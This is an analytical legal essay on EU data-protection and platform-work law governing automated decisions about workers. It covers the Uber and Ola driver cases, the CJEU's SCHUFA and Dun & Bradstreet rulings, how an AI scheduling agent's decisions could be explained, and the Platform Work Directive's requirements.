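Between 2018 and 2020, Uber accused four drivers in Britain and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that each received a message calling the decision final. Only one message specified what the driver had supposedly done. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them and took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them.

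Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data and flagged suspicious patterns. A specialised risk team then investigated each flag, following internal protocols that required staff to look beyond the software's information, and Uber closed an account only if two team members agreed. (Uber's own privacy notice at the time gave the deactivation of fraudulent users as an example of automated decision-making, which did not help.)

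On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. Requiring two people to agree adds little if both read the same flag and follow the same protocol. The same court found that one of Ola's decisions was fully automated and ordered the company to explain it. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

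A month later the court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This was a default judgment, given because Uber did not answer the claim, so it is poor evidence of how judges viewed Uber's risk team.

### The appeal

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled for three of them. The effects of the decisions were easy to establish because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts, so they could no longer earn money through the app. The judges also found that Uber had profiled the drivers, using data from its software to assess their reliability and behaviour.

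That left the human role. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court held that it had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It gave several reasons:

- Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions about these three drivers.
- It had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond to the accusation.
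- It had no examples or figures, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

The other driver lost because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. His case had also gone through Uber's fraud process, so the interview seems to explain most of the difference in outcome. This is a fairly low bar, since an interviewer can listen and then do what the software suggested. Real review also doesn't always require an interview, because a careful investigator can sometimes clear a driver from the file alone. But a company can prove that an interview took place, and the driver gets a chance to supply facts that the software lacked.

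The court found that Uber had failed to show that reading the files in Kraków made a difference, not that nobody there had read them. Uber said it was disappointed that the judges had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and stressed that the rulings concerned a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

### The penalty

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and roughly how much weight each carried. Uber had argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the judges did not accept this as a reason for withholding everything.

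On 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. The penalty of €4,000 a day had by then reached €584,000, which was due to the drivers, although several news outlets called it a fine. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*, Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the higher court had already dismissed as symbolic, and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. It had disclosed nothing about the automated flags that started the process. Judge Dudok van Heel refused to cap the penalty and suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

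Uber had more success in the remaining driver's case. It told him that a rule had compared his completed rides with the cancelled rides for which he collected a fee, and had flagged him for having too many of the latter in a short time. He wanted to know the threshold. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) reports that the judge agreed with Uber that revealing it would make it "childishly easy" to cheat while staying just below the limit. No court had yet decided whether any of the three drivers had committed fraud.

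### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since gone much further than the court did. In August 2026 it fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States.

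The authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking long detours, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". That makes it an easier case than the one about the risk team, where somebody had at least handled the files. It also shows that a temporary suspension can be serious enough for Article 22, even if the driver is soon back at work.

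Uber is appealing. It says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also told DutchNews that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by automated means alone (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*), which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did so. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers one year and excludes drivers the software suspended on suspicion of fraud.

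A foundation called WIE International has begun a collective action for drivers in seven countries. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. If the courts agree, the article would cover the daily running of a platform as well as dismissals. The law may change before they rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that under this proposal, an organisation could fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

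### When a score is the decision

Uber's argument depended on the decision being made at the end, when two people agreed to close an account. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has since made that harder to argue with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down an applicant, known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose the factors and weights. It said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

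The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having a human at the bank makes no difference if that person nearly always follows the score. The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the bank, which does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations.

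The same reasoning would fit Uber's fraud flags quite well. If the risk team had closed nearly every account that the software flagged, the flag would have counted as the decision, however many people signed it off. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank are separate companies, whereas Uber held all the information and could not have sent a driver elsewhere for it. But the same reasoning lets courts measure how often people depart from what the software proposes, instead of guessing how hard those people thought.

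### The Andon Market dismissal under EU law

Andon Market is in San Francisco, so the GDPR did not protect the dismissed worker. If it had, the dismissal would clearly have been a decision with legal effects, and the dispute would have been about whether it was based "solely" on automated processing.

Andon Labs could argue that humans made the decision. A staff member's remark about an earlier warning led Luna to recommend dismissal instead of the warning it had proposed. Luna also offered a milder alternative, so people at the lab had a choice. They could have rejected its recommendation, as they rejected Luna's preferred replacement. Uber had no comparable example to give the Court of Appeal.

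The worker's lawyer would answer that nearly all of this influence came before the recommendation. A person who gives an agent a fact and then accepts its conclusion has not reviewed that conclusion, just as a clerk who types an applicant's salary into a credit-scoring system has not decided on the loan. Luna weighed the evidence and chose the grounds. The lab's promise to step in over illegal or unethical decisions sounds more like a check for scandals than a fresh look at whether this person should lose their job. If nobody asked for the worker's side before deciding, the case also resembles those of the three drivers who won. If the lab adopts almost all of Luna's recommendations about staff, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the recommendation was the decision, but one dismissal is too few to show whether the lab does so.

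Andon Labs probably has the better of this, provided it kept the messages. The staff member did more than approve an outcome: the intervention changed it. But winning on this point would have an odd consequence. A faithful explanation would have to include the staff member's remark, yet the remark is also the lab's best evidence that the decision was not solely automated, and so, on the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, that the worker has no right to an account of how Luna reasoned. The more a human had steered the agent, the less the lab would have to explain about the agent. (The EU's directive on platform work avoids this result by covering decisions that software has "taken or supported", but a shop is not a platform.)

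Some of Luna's other decisions fit Article 22 better than the dismissal does. Job applicants whom Luna turned down have a strong claim if nobody at the lab looked at their applications, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Luna's changes to the rota also mostly happened without human involvement. Moving one shift is unlikely to be significant enough for the article to apply, but cutting someone's hours week after week might be.

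### What a real reviewer does

A human reviewer needs to know what the agent proposed, the evidence for it, and what other people had told the agent. Otherwise a reviewer at Andon Labs could be reassured by a recommendation that looked like Luna's independent view but had been suggested by a colleague. The reviewer should also understand the job and the rules well enough to notice a bad reason. This is presumably why the Court of Appeal wanted to know about the qualifications of the staff in Kraków.

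The reviewer must be able to reject the proposal. The Dutch authority's draft guidance from March 2025 calls for genuine authority to overrule the software. Formal authority may not be enough, because someone who gets three minutes per case, or who has to justify only disagreements to a manager, will mostly agree. Reviewers also need access to the underlying records and to the person concerned. Ideally they are not the people who asked for the recommendation, though a company as small as Andon Labs may find that difficult.

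The reviewer also has to use these powers. Under the Dutch draft, assessors are expected to overrule the software when the case calls for it. In a dismissal, that means examining the evidence directly, hearing the worker before the decision takes effect, and recording why the proposal was right or wrong. BDK Advokati likewise concludes from the Uber judgment that people need a real opportunity to respond before the company decides.

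If reviewers never overrule the agent, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive, and the employer can't tell which from the overrule rate alone. The employer can test the reviewers by slipping in a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. The test is worth repeating whenever the agent improves, because the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when their AI system was more accurate.

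## What counts as a meaningful explanation

Once a court accepts that software made a decision about a worker, the employer owes that worker an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR requires the explanation to give "meaningful information". Judges in Amsterdam interpreted that phrase when drivers asked Uber and Ola for their data, and in 2025 the EU's highest court gave an interpretation that national courts have to follow.

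### A copy and an explanation

Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data even if a human made the decision, such as a manager who dismissed a worker. On the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, only people facing automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the "logic involved". The organisation must provide both the data and the explanation in plain language.

The copy and the explanation are useful for different things. A driver with a copy of her file can see that Uber recorded the wrong rating, but not whether ratings affect which rides she gets. An explanation might tell her that they do without revealing that hers is wrong.

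Scholars disagreed for years about whether the explanation has to cover the individual decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that an organisation need only describe in general how its system works, because the phrase about explaining "the decision reached" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which is not binding. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles replied that the question was wrongly framed, because the GDPR's rights, such as the right to contest an automated decision, together require an explanation in practice.

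### What the drivers asked for

In 2018 a group of British drivers asked Uber for their data and later sued because it did not provide everything, according to ComplyCloud's *Uber, right to access and data portability*. Drivers for Ola brought a similar case. The Amsterdam District Court decided both cases in March 2021. The Court of Appeal ruled on them on 4 April 2023, the same day it ruled on the drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. By then the Uber case involved six drivers and the Ola case three, according to TaxiPoint.

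Some of the requests concerned specific software. Uber's "batched matching" groups nearby drivers and passengers and picks the best pairings within the group. Its "upfront pricing" calculates the fare before the trip. Ola had a "fraud probability score", which estimated how likely a driver was to cheat, and an "earnings profile" of each driver.

| Request | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
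|---|---|---|
| Uber: ride matching | Refused, because the effect on drivers was too small | Granted |
| Uber: upfront pricing | Refused for all but one driver, because the others had not worked under it | Granted |
| Uber: ratings | Granted an anonymised overview | Treated rating as automated decision-making, according to the drivers' lawyer |
| Uber: internal profiles and tags | Refused, because drivers could not verify them | Granted |
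| Ola: fraud probability score | Granted the personal data behind it | Ordered Ola to explain how it uses the score |
| Ola: earnings profile | Granted the personal data behind it | Ordered Ola to explain how it uses the profile |
| Ola: ride matching | Refused, because Ola's general document was enough | Ordered Ola to explain the part that scores and profiles play |

The 2021 judges accepted that no human took part in matching Uber's drivers with passengers, but thought that a single match did not affect a driver enough for Article 22 to apply. The appeal judges considered the combined effect of these matches, which seems clearly better because a driver's income depends on all of them together.

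The District Court's refusal in 2021 to order disclosure of the tags was odder. Uber uses tags, which are descriptions, to assess a driver's behaviour. The court reasoned that drivers have no right to see a tag because they cannot verify it. But a label that a company has attached to someone, and that they cannot check, is surely one of the first things they would want to see. The appeal court ordered Uber to disclose the tags.

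Ola did worse than Uber in court in 2021. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the District Court also ordered Ola to disclose the data behind its decisions on penalties and deductions, and the data used by Guardian, its system for detecting irregularities. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that one deduction from a driver's earnings had been entirely automated.

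WageIndicator reports that the appeal judges held that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. In the case about closed accounts, they asked for the factors and their approximate weight. Metikoš takes this to mean that a company must explain the actual decision rather than describe its software in general. The companies' trade secrets argument failed here too, because a company can protect its secrets by giving a partial explanation.

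(Anyone looking for the Uber access judgment probably wants ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796. WageIndicator lists it as 793, but Metikoš cites 793 for the refusal of one driver's request, which fits the case about closed accounts. The Ola judgment is 804.)

ComplyCloud reports that in 2021 the District Court rejected the drivers' request for data on driving behaviour and phone use during trips because the request was too vague. The drivers also could not find out which passenger had given which rating. The companies are partly responsible for the vagueness, because a driver who does not know that tags exist can't ask for them by name. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023) mentions the same difficulty for platform workers across Europe.

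### What the drivers could do with it

The appeal court gave Uber a month to comply and set a penalty for delay. It also held that a PDF does not satisfy the separate right to data portability, which lets people move the data they have given one service to another. A PDF is easy to read but hard to load into a spreadsheet, which is a problem for a driver with several thousand trips.

Little is public about what the two companies then sent. In its 2026 collective action, WIE International alleges that drivers still do not know which data Uber uses, what it concludes from them or how those conclusions affect pay. This is the account of a claimant seeking damages. Even if it is true, Uber may have fully complied with the 2023 judgment, because the court ordered it to give explanations only to the drivers who had sued.

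The copies of drivers' data seem to have been more useful than the explanations. WIE International's economists used records of completed trips, which drivers had obtained through access requests, to estimate the drivers' losses. But no driver could have made that estimate from one file, and it doesn't show why a particular trip paid what it did.

### Asking for other reasons

Uber also argued in 2021 that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted to build a database and use it against the company. The District Court rejected this, holding that people do not have to give a reason for an access request.

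The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which would also rewrite Article 22, would make Uber's argument easier to win. It would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers have a real complaint, because answering a request can take days of staff time and some people surely make requests mainly to put pressure on the other side in a dispute.

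These purposes overlap. A dismissed worker who asks for her file wants to check that its data are right because she hopes to get her job back. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) includes going to court and claiming compensation among the things that access is supposed to make possible. A rule against abuse could be harmless if judges applied it only to people with no interest in the file's contents, but if employers could apply it to anyone preparing a claim, workers would lose the right when they most needed it. A union that collects its members' data would be in an even weaker position, since it would be doing roughly what Uber complained about.

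### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The same judgment is the EU court's main ruling on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked the agency how it had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy.

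In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not an adequate explanation. The city of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the decision, then concluded that the agency had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing more. She sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should get four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
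- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data counted the same, such as a band of ages.

The expert would also have given her a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the EU court whether the GDPR required that much disclosure.

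The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it had produced for her. The ruling largely ended the old dispute among scholars. The agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from this duty.

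The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Either could be accurate and still not help the person contest the decision, which is the purpose of the explanation. Most people cannot work out from a thirty-term formula why they were refused a phone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that in India the person may be reading the explanation in a second language on a basic phone.

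Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, is much more critical of this part of the ruling, arguing that it excludes the technical information an outside expert would need. That slightly overstates the judgment, which held that a formula alone is insufficient but did not forbid providing one along with a plain explanation. Metikoš is probably right about the practical effect, though, because a company that wants to keep its formula secret can now point out that the court did not require its disclosure.

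Metikoš also objects that people have got "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". This is too harsh on the law as written, because the words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, and the court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it had sent CK and the one behind the refusal. But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision rested on what the agency told her, and the EU court did not grant her that. She can check that the agency has her correct date of birth, but not that it gave her age the weight it claims. An inaccurate explanation is therefore unlawful, but the person who receives it will have trouble finding out that it is inaccurate.

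When a system is hard to explain, different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model, and the company chooses which one to send. Metikoš worries that the company will choose the one most likely to calm people down. On this view, the solution is to use simple models for important decisions, so that there is one explanation that anybody can verify.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to tell CK more to protect a trade secret. Austrian law supported the refusal because it generally denied people access to information when that access would compromise a business secret. The EU court held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion of this kind, so someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

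A company that thinks part of an explanation is secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation contains data about other people.

Uber refused to tell a driver how many cancelled rides were too many. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judge worried that revealing the threshold would help drivers cheat could look at it privately before deciding, and might order partial disclosure, such as telling the driver whether he was just over the threshold or far beyond it. That would help him judge whether a week of unlucky cancellations explained the flag.

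The procedure is slow, though. Metikoš points out that data protection authorities are already overloaded, and thinks companies will send them explanations to review as a delaying tactic. Even without such delays, CK's case took more than five years to get from her first court victory to the EU court's ruling, and she then had to return to the court in Vienna. Her case was only about a phone contract, and few people can wait that long for an explanation of why they lost their job.

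### Explaining by changing the data

The EU court suggested that a company could explain a profile without disclosing its formula by telling the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might have told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Such an explanation is short, reveals little that a competitor could use, and gives the person something to act on or dispute. The court left national judges to decide when this kind of explanation is enough.

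An explanation can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who assumes that the bank's advice will still hold once she has followed it. By then she may be two years older, and with some models the difference in age alone can change the decision.

Another difficulty arises when a decision has several causes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that the assets were over the limit. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

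Here, a reason is a set of facts that is enough by itself to cause the refusal, when no smaller part of it would be. A person can reverse the decision by changing facts cited in the explanation only if the cited facts they can change include at least one from every reason. In the housing case, the assets alone are one reason and the home alone is another. An explanation that cites only the assets is true, but changing them would not reverse the refusal because the home would still be enough to cause it.

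Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, covering software access and American benefits, and scored 141,750 explanations. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, citing only one correct reason almost never gave people enough information to reverse it. The leading commercial models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of refusals with more than one reason, but most of the stronger setups fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule behind a refusal was a simple change that helped. The scoring was generous, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the refusal, even if it did not tell the person which change to make.

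Because these were fixed rules with exact answers, the failures were in the explanations. An employer that lets a language model write its explanations should expect the same problem, and checking that each stated reason is true will not reveal it.

### The logic of an agent

Dun & Bradstreet had a formula that CK never saw, but an AI agent such as Luna has no formula in any useful sense. The closest equivalent is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The deployer often doesn't have them, and nobody could work out the reason for a decision by reading them. The agent's decisions also depend on its instructions, memory and messages.

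The EU court's wording fits an agent surprisingly well. The principles would be the instructions and rules the agent was working from, and the procedure would be what it consulted and who could intervene. The word "actually" means that an explanation can't cite rules the agent wasn't using. While Luna was not using its handbook, for example, Andon Labs could not have explained a decision by sending the worker the handbook's attendance rule.

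An employer could not satisfy the court by sending the agent's full log either. The log would describe every step in detail, which the court found insufficient, and a month's scheduling might fill hundreds of pages. The worker may still be entitled to parts of the log under the right to a copy, because the court treats data that an organisation generates about a person as personal data. That should include a note about her in the agent's memory. So the worker should get a short explanation and, if she asks, the notes and messages that concern her.

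Factors unrelated to the worker can shape an agent's decision. If a manager tells the agent to cut wage costs by a tenth, this may affect a worker's hours more than anything she has done. That order should count as one of the principles, and an explanation that left it out would give her a false idea of the cause. An employer might argue that it need only explain how the agent used her personal data, but the court described the "logic" as covering the use of personal data "and other data". A change of model might also belong in the explanation if her hours fell in the week the employer switched, since different models can produce different decisions in the same case.

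Changing the data is a less reliable test for an agent, because it may answer differently when run again with the same data. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) therefore ask how changing the prompt affects the probability of a certain kind of output. They hide parts of the prompt, run the model repeatedly, and use a second program to check each output for a feature such as hostile language.

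They mostly cover up single words, but suggest that a business could cover up whole documents, sections of company policy or personal data about somebody. For a schedule, the feature to check could be whether a worker gets fewer than 20 hours. If she gets fewer than 20 in nine runs out of ten with a certain note in the agent's memory, and in one out of ten without it, the note very probably mattered. This does not prove what happened when the agent made the original schedule, but it is much better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

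### Marta's hours

Suppose that Marta works at a garden centre in the EU where an agent draws up the schedule. In June it nearly halves her hours, and no human checks the result. Suppose also that a court would consider this serious enough to count as an automated decision. She asks for an explanation, and the garden centre sends her this:

> 1. Our scheduling agent gave you 16 hours a week in June instead of your usual 30. No manager checked the schedule before we sent it to you.
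> 2. The agent used your availability form, your attendance record since March and your messages to it.
> 3. We had told it to favour people who can work on Saturdays and rarely cancel at short notice.
> 4. It counted two late cancellations in May. It also had a note in its memory that you "don't want Saturdays", which it wrote after you asked for one Saturday off.
> 5. We ran the schedule again, 20 times for each change. You still got under 20 hours in 17 of the runs without the note, 16 of the runs without the cancellations and one of the runs without either.
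> 6. We have left out what the agent recorded about your colleagues.
> 7. If something here is wrong, or you want a manager to look at your hours again, you can reply to this message.
> 8. We have attached your messages to the agent and its notes about you.

| Part | Would *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* require it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Automated decision and its effect | Article 15 already does |
| 2. Data used | Yes |
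| 3. Instructions | Yes, in plain words; probably not the full prompt |
| 4. How they applied to Marta | Yes, because she has a right to an explanation of her own result |
| 5. Results with changed data | No, but a judge could accept a comparison like this as a good explanation |
| 6. Colleagues' data left out | No, but if the missing parts belong in the explanation, an authority or court has to decide whether she gets them |
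| 7. Correction and human review | No; these come from other rights in the GDPR |
| 8. Copies | No; this is the separate right to a copy |

The fourth part is probably the most useful to Marta. She asked for one Saturday off, and the agent turned this into a general preference. The note looks ordinary, so nobody else at the garden centre would have spotted the mistake by reading it, but she can spot it at once.

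The fifth part would stop her from expecting too much. Correcting the note would probably not restore her hours by itself, because the cancellations were nearly enough to cause the cut on their own. If the garden centre had mentioned only the cancellations, its explanation would have been true, but she could have gone all summer without cancelling a shift and still been working 16 hours a week.

A busier employer might instead write that its agent "considers availability, reliability and business needs equally". This is about as informative as what Dun & Bradstreet told CK, and it should fail for the same reason. The longer letter would take little more work to produce, since a computer can do the 60 extra runs quickly and unsupervised. But the garden centre could do those runs only if it had saved the agent's instructions and memory as they were on the day the agent drew up the schedule.

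## What the EU Platform Work Directive requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers decisions that software only supports as well as those it makes. In countries that have implemented it, a courier in the same position as the Uber drivers in Amsterdam can now avoid most of their argument over human involvement. The drivers spent years disputing whether staff in Kraków had made a real decision, because their right to an explanation under the GDPR depended on the answer.

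The Platform Work Directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to bring those laws into force. It makes it easier for people who work through apps to claim employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also regulates algorithmic management. Most of its rights to information also apply to the self-employed, so a courier can ask why she gets so few orders without first proving that she is an employee.

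### From the application to the first change

Suppose that Ines wants to deliver meals for an app in a country whose law copies the directive word for word. Before the selection starts, the platform has to tell her briefly about any automated systems it uses to choose couriers. No later than her first working day, it has to give her a written document in plain language about the systems that directly affect her. Article 9 lists what the document must cover:

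- which automated systems the platform uses or is about to introduce;
- what it monitors, why and how, including ratings by customers, and who receives the data;
- what kinds of decision the systems take or support;
- the main parameters, their relative importance, and how her data and behaviour influence the result;
- the grounds on which the platform suspends or closes accounts or refuses payment.

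A statement that the app "considers distance, ratings and reliability" would not satisfy the article, because it leaves out their relative importance. The platform would probably comply by writing that it offers each order to the nearest couriers first, then to whoever has accepted the most orders in the past 30 days, and that ratings rarely matter. The article does not clearly require exact thresholds. Under these rules, the driver who asked Uber how many cancelled rides were too many would have learned on his first day that he could lose his account for collecting too many cancellation fees, but he might still not have learned the limit.

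Ines can ask for this information again at any time, and can also ask for a comprehensive and detailed version covering all the relevant systems. The platform must inform her before it introduces a change that affects her working conditions, the organisation of work or the way it monitors her. The directive sets no notice period, so telling her five minutes before the change appears to be enough.

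These rules are written for changes that somebody at the platform decides on and then introduces, but an AI agent's behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, stopped applying its attendance rule when it lost its handbook and started again when a human told it to search its memory. A switch to a new model is easier to classify. If the new model is harsher about lateness, working conditions have changed, but the deployer will know this in advance only if it has tested both models on the same cases. The deployer would need similar tests to state the relative importance of an agent's main parameters, since an agent has no list of weightings to copy.

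### The suspension

In June the platform's fraud software flags Ines for marking orders as delivered too early. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end her account or contract, or any other decision that harms her as much. The GDPR allows companies to automate such decisions in some cases, such as when the person consents. The Directive removes that option for platforms, so the automatic suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would be unlawful, however brief.

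How much this bans depends on what "restrict" means. The Platform Work Directive defines it in the preamble as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. On a broad reading, software that offers Ines half as many orders because of her rating has restricted her account, and a human should have made that decision. A platform would reply that it ranks couriers for every order, which is too often for a human to make each decision. Courts will have to decide what counts as a restriction, presumably setting the threshold somewhere between ranking a courier lower and offering her no orders at all.

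The directive also does not define when a human counts as having made a decision. An employee who clicks through 40 fraud flags an hour has arguably made 40 decisions. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee their systems and override them, and may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing so. But the person who suspends Ines need not be one of these overseers. Without a definition, national courts will probably rely on the GDPR cases about symbolic involvement.

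The platform must give Ines a written statement of reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The same deadline applies if software has taken or supported a decision to refuse her payment, change her contractual status or alter another essential part of the relationship. For less serious decisions she can get an oral or written explanation "without undue delay", and the platform must give her a contact person competent to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons. According to the preamble, this right extends to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", so she could ask why she has had so few orders all month. The Amsterdam District Court, by contrast, had rejected drivers' claims because a single match mattered too little.

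The directive does not require the platform to hear from Ines before it suspends her. The platform can give its reasons at the same time as the suspension, which leaves her to contest a decision already made. National dismissal rules, which the directive does not affect, may entitle her to a hearing.

### The review

If Ines was suspended on 10 June and asks for a review on 14 June, the platform must reply in writing by 28 June. The reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", so a standard paragraph about community guidelines is not enough. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which may include switching off the system.

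The platform has two weeks from "the adoption of the decision" to correct a wrongful decision. Read literally, this means it must lift Ines's suspension by 24 June, four days before it has to answer her. A platform would probably argue that "the decision" means the outcome of the review. On either reading, Ines may go without income for two weeks, because the directive does not reopen her account in the meantime. Article 11 is titled "Human review", but it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who suspended her.

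Article 11 does not apply if Ines is a "business user" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which roughly means a self-employed person who uses an online intermediary to sell to consumers. She would then have to rely on that regulation to get reasons for decisions and have them reviewed, though she would keep her rights under Articles 9 and 10. This exemption gives platforms that have long insisted their couriers are independent businesses another reason to do so.

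If Ines leaves for a rival app, she can take her data with her. The GDPR's right to data portability covers only data she provided herself. Article 9 adds data generated by her work, including ratings and reviews, as long as this does not harm customers' own data rights. The preamble calls for a machine-readable format, which rules out the sort of PDF Uber's drivers received. The platform has to provide free tools for the transfer and, if she asks, send the data directly to a third party, which could be a rival app or a union. A rival app may not take ratings from another app's customers into account.

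At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions by its systems have affected people, including whether they were treated equally. Workers' representatives take part, and Ines can ask for the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act on it. An agent's model can change more than once between evaluations. Andon Market opened in April 2026 and seems to have used three models by December.

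### Decisions that software supports

The directive defines an automated decision-making system as one that a platform uses "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect people, including decisions about recruitment, pay, working time, the allocation of work and the closing of accounts. If software flags a courier and two employees then study her file for an hour, she is still entitled to the reasons for the decision. Uber's main argument in Amsterdam would therefore have failed under the directive, because Uber would have owed the drivers an explanation even if it had shown that its risk team did careful work.

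Having staff steer the agent also does not reduce a deployer's obligations. If Andon Market were a platform, the staff member's remark about an earlier warning would belong in the explanation of the dismissal, as one of the "facts, circumstances and reasons having led to the decision".

The rules will be harder to enforce when AI supports a decision informally. A manager at a delivery company might paste a courier's record into a chatbot and ask whether to let her go. The chatbot has supported the decision in any ordinary sense, so the courier should receive written reasons. But she will not know that the manager used a chatbot, and the company may not know either.

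The directive also departs from the GDPR on consent. According to the preamble, people who depend on a platform for work cannot freely refuse consent, so the platform should not use it as the legal basis for processing their data.

### Data that platforms may not use

Some data are off limits whatever the platform discloses. Under Article 7, its automated systems may not:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state;
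- process data on private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- use data to predict whether someone will, for example, join a union or go on strike;
- infer things like ethnic origin, migration status, health, religion, political opinions or union membership;
- identify someone by searching for their face or other biometric data in a database.

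The bans apply from the start of recruitment and cover any automated system that helps make even a minor decision about the person. Platforms may still check a courier's selfie against her own stored photo if other laws allow it.

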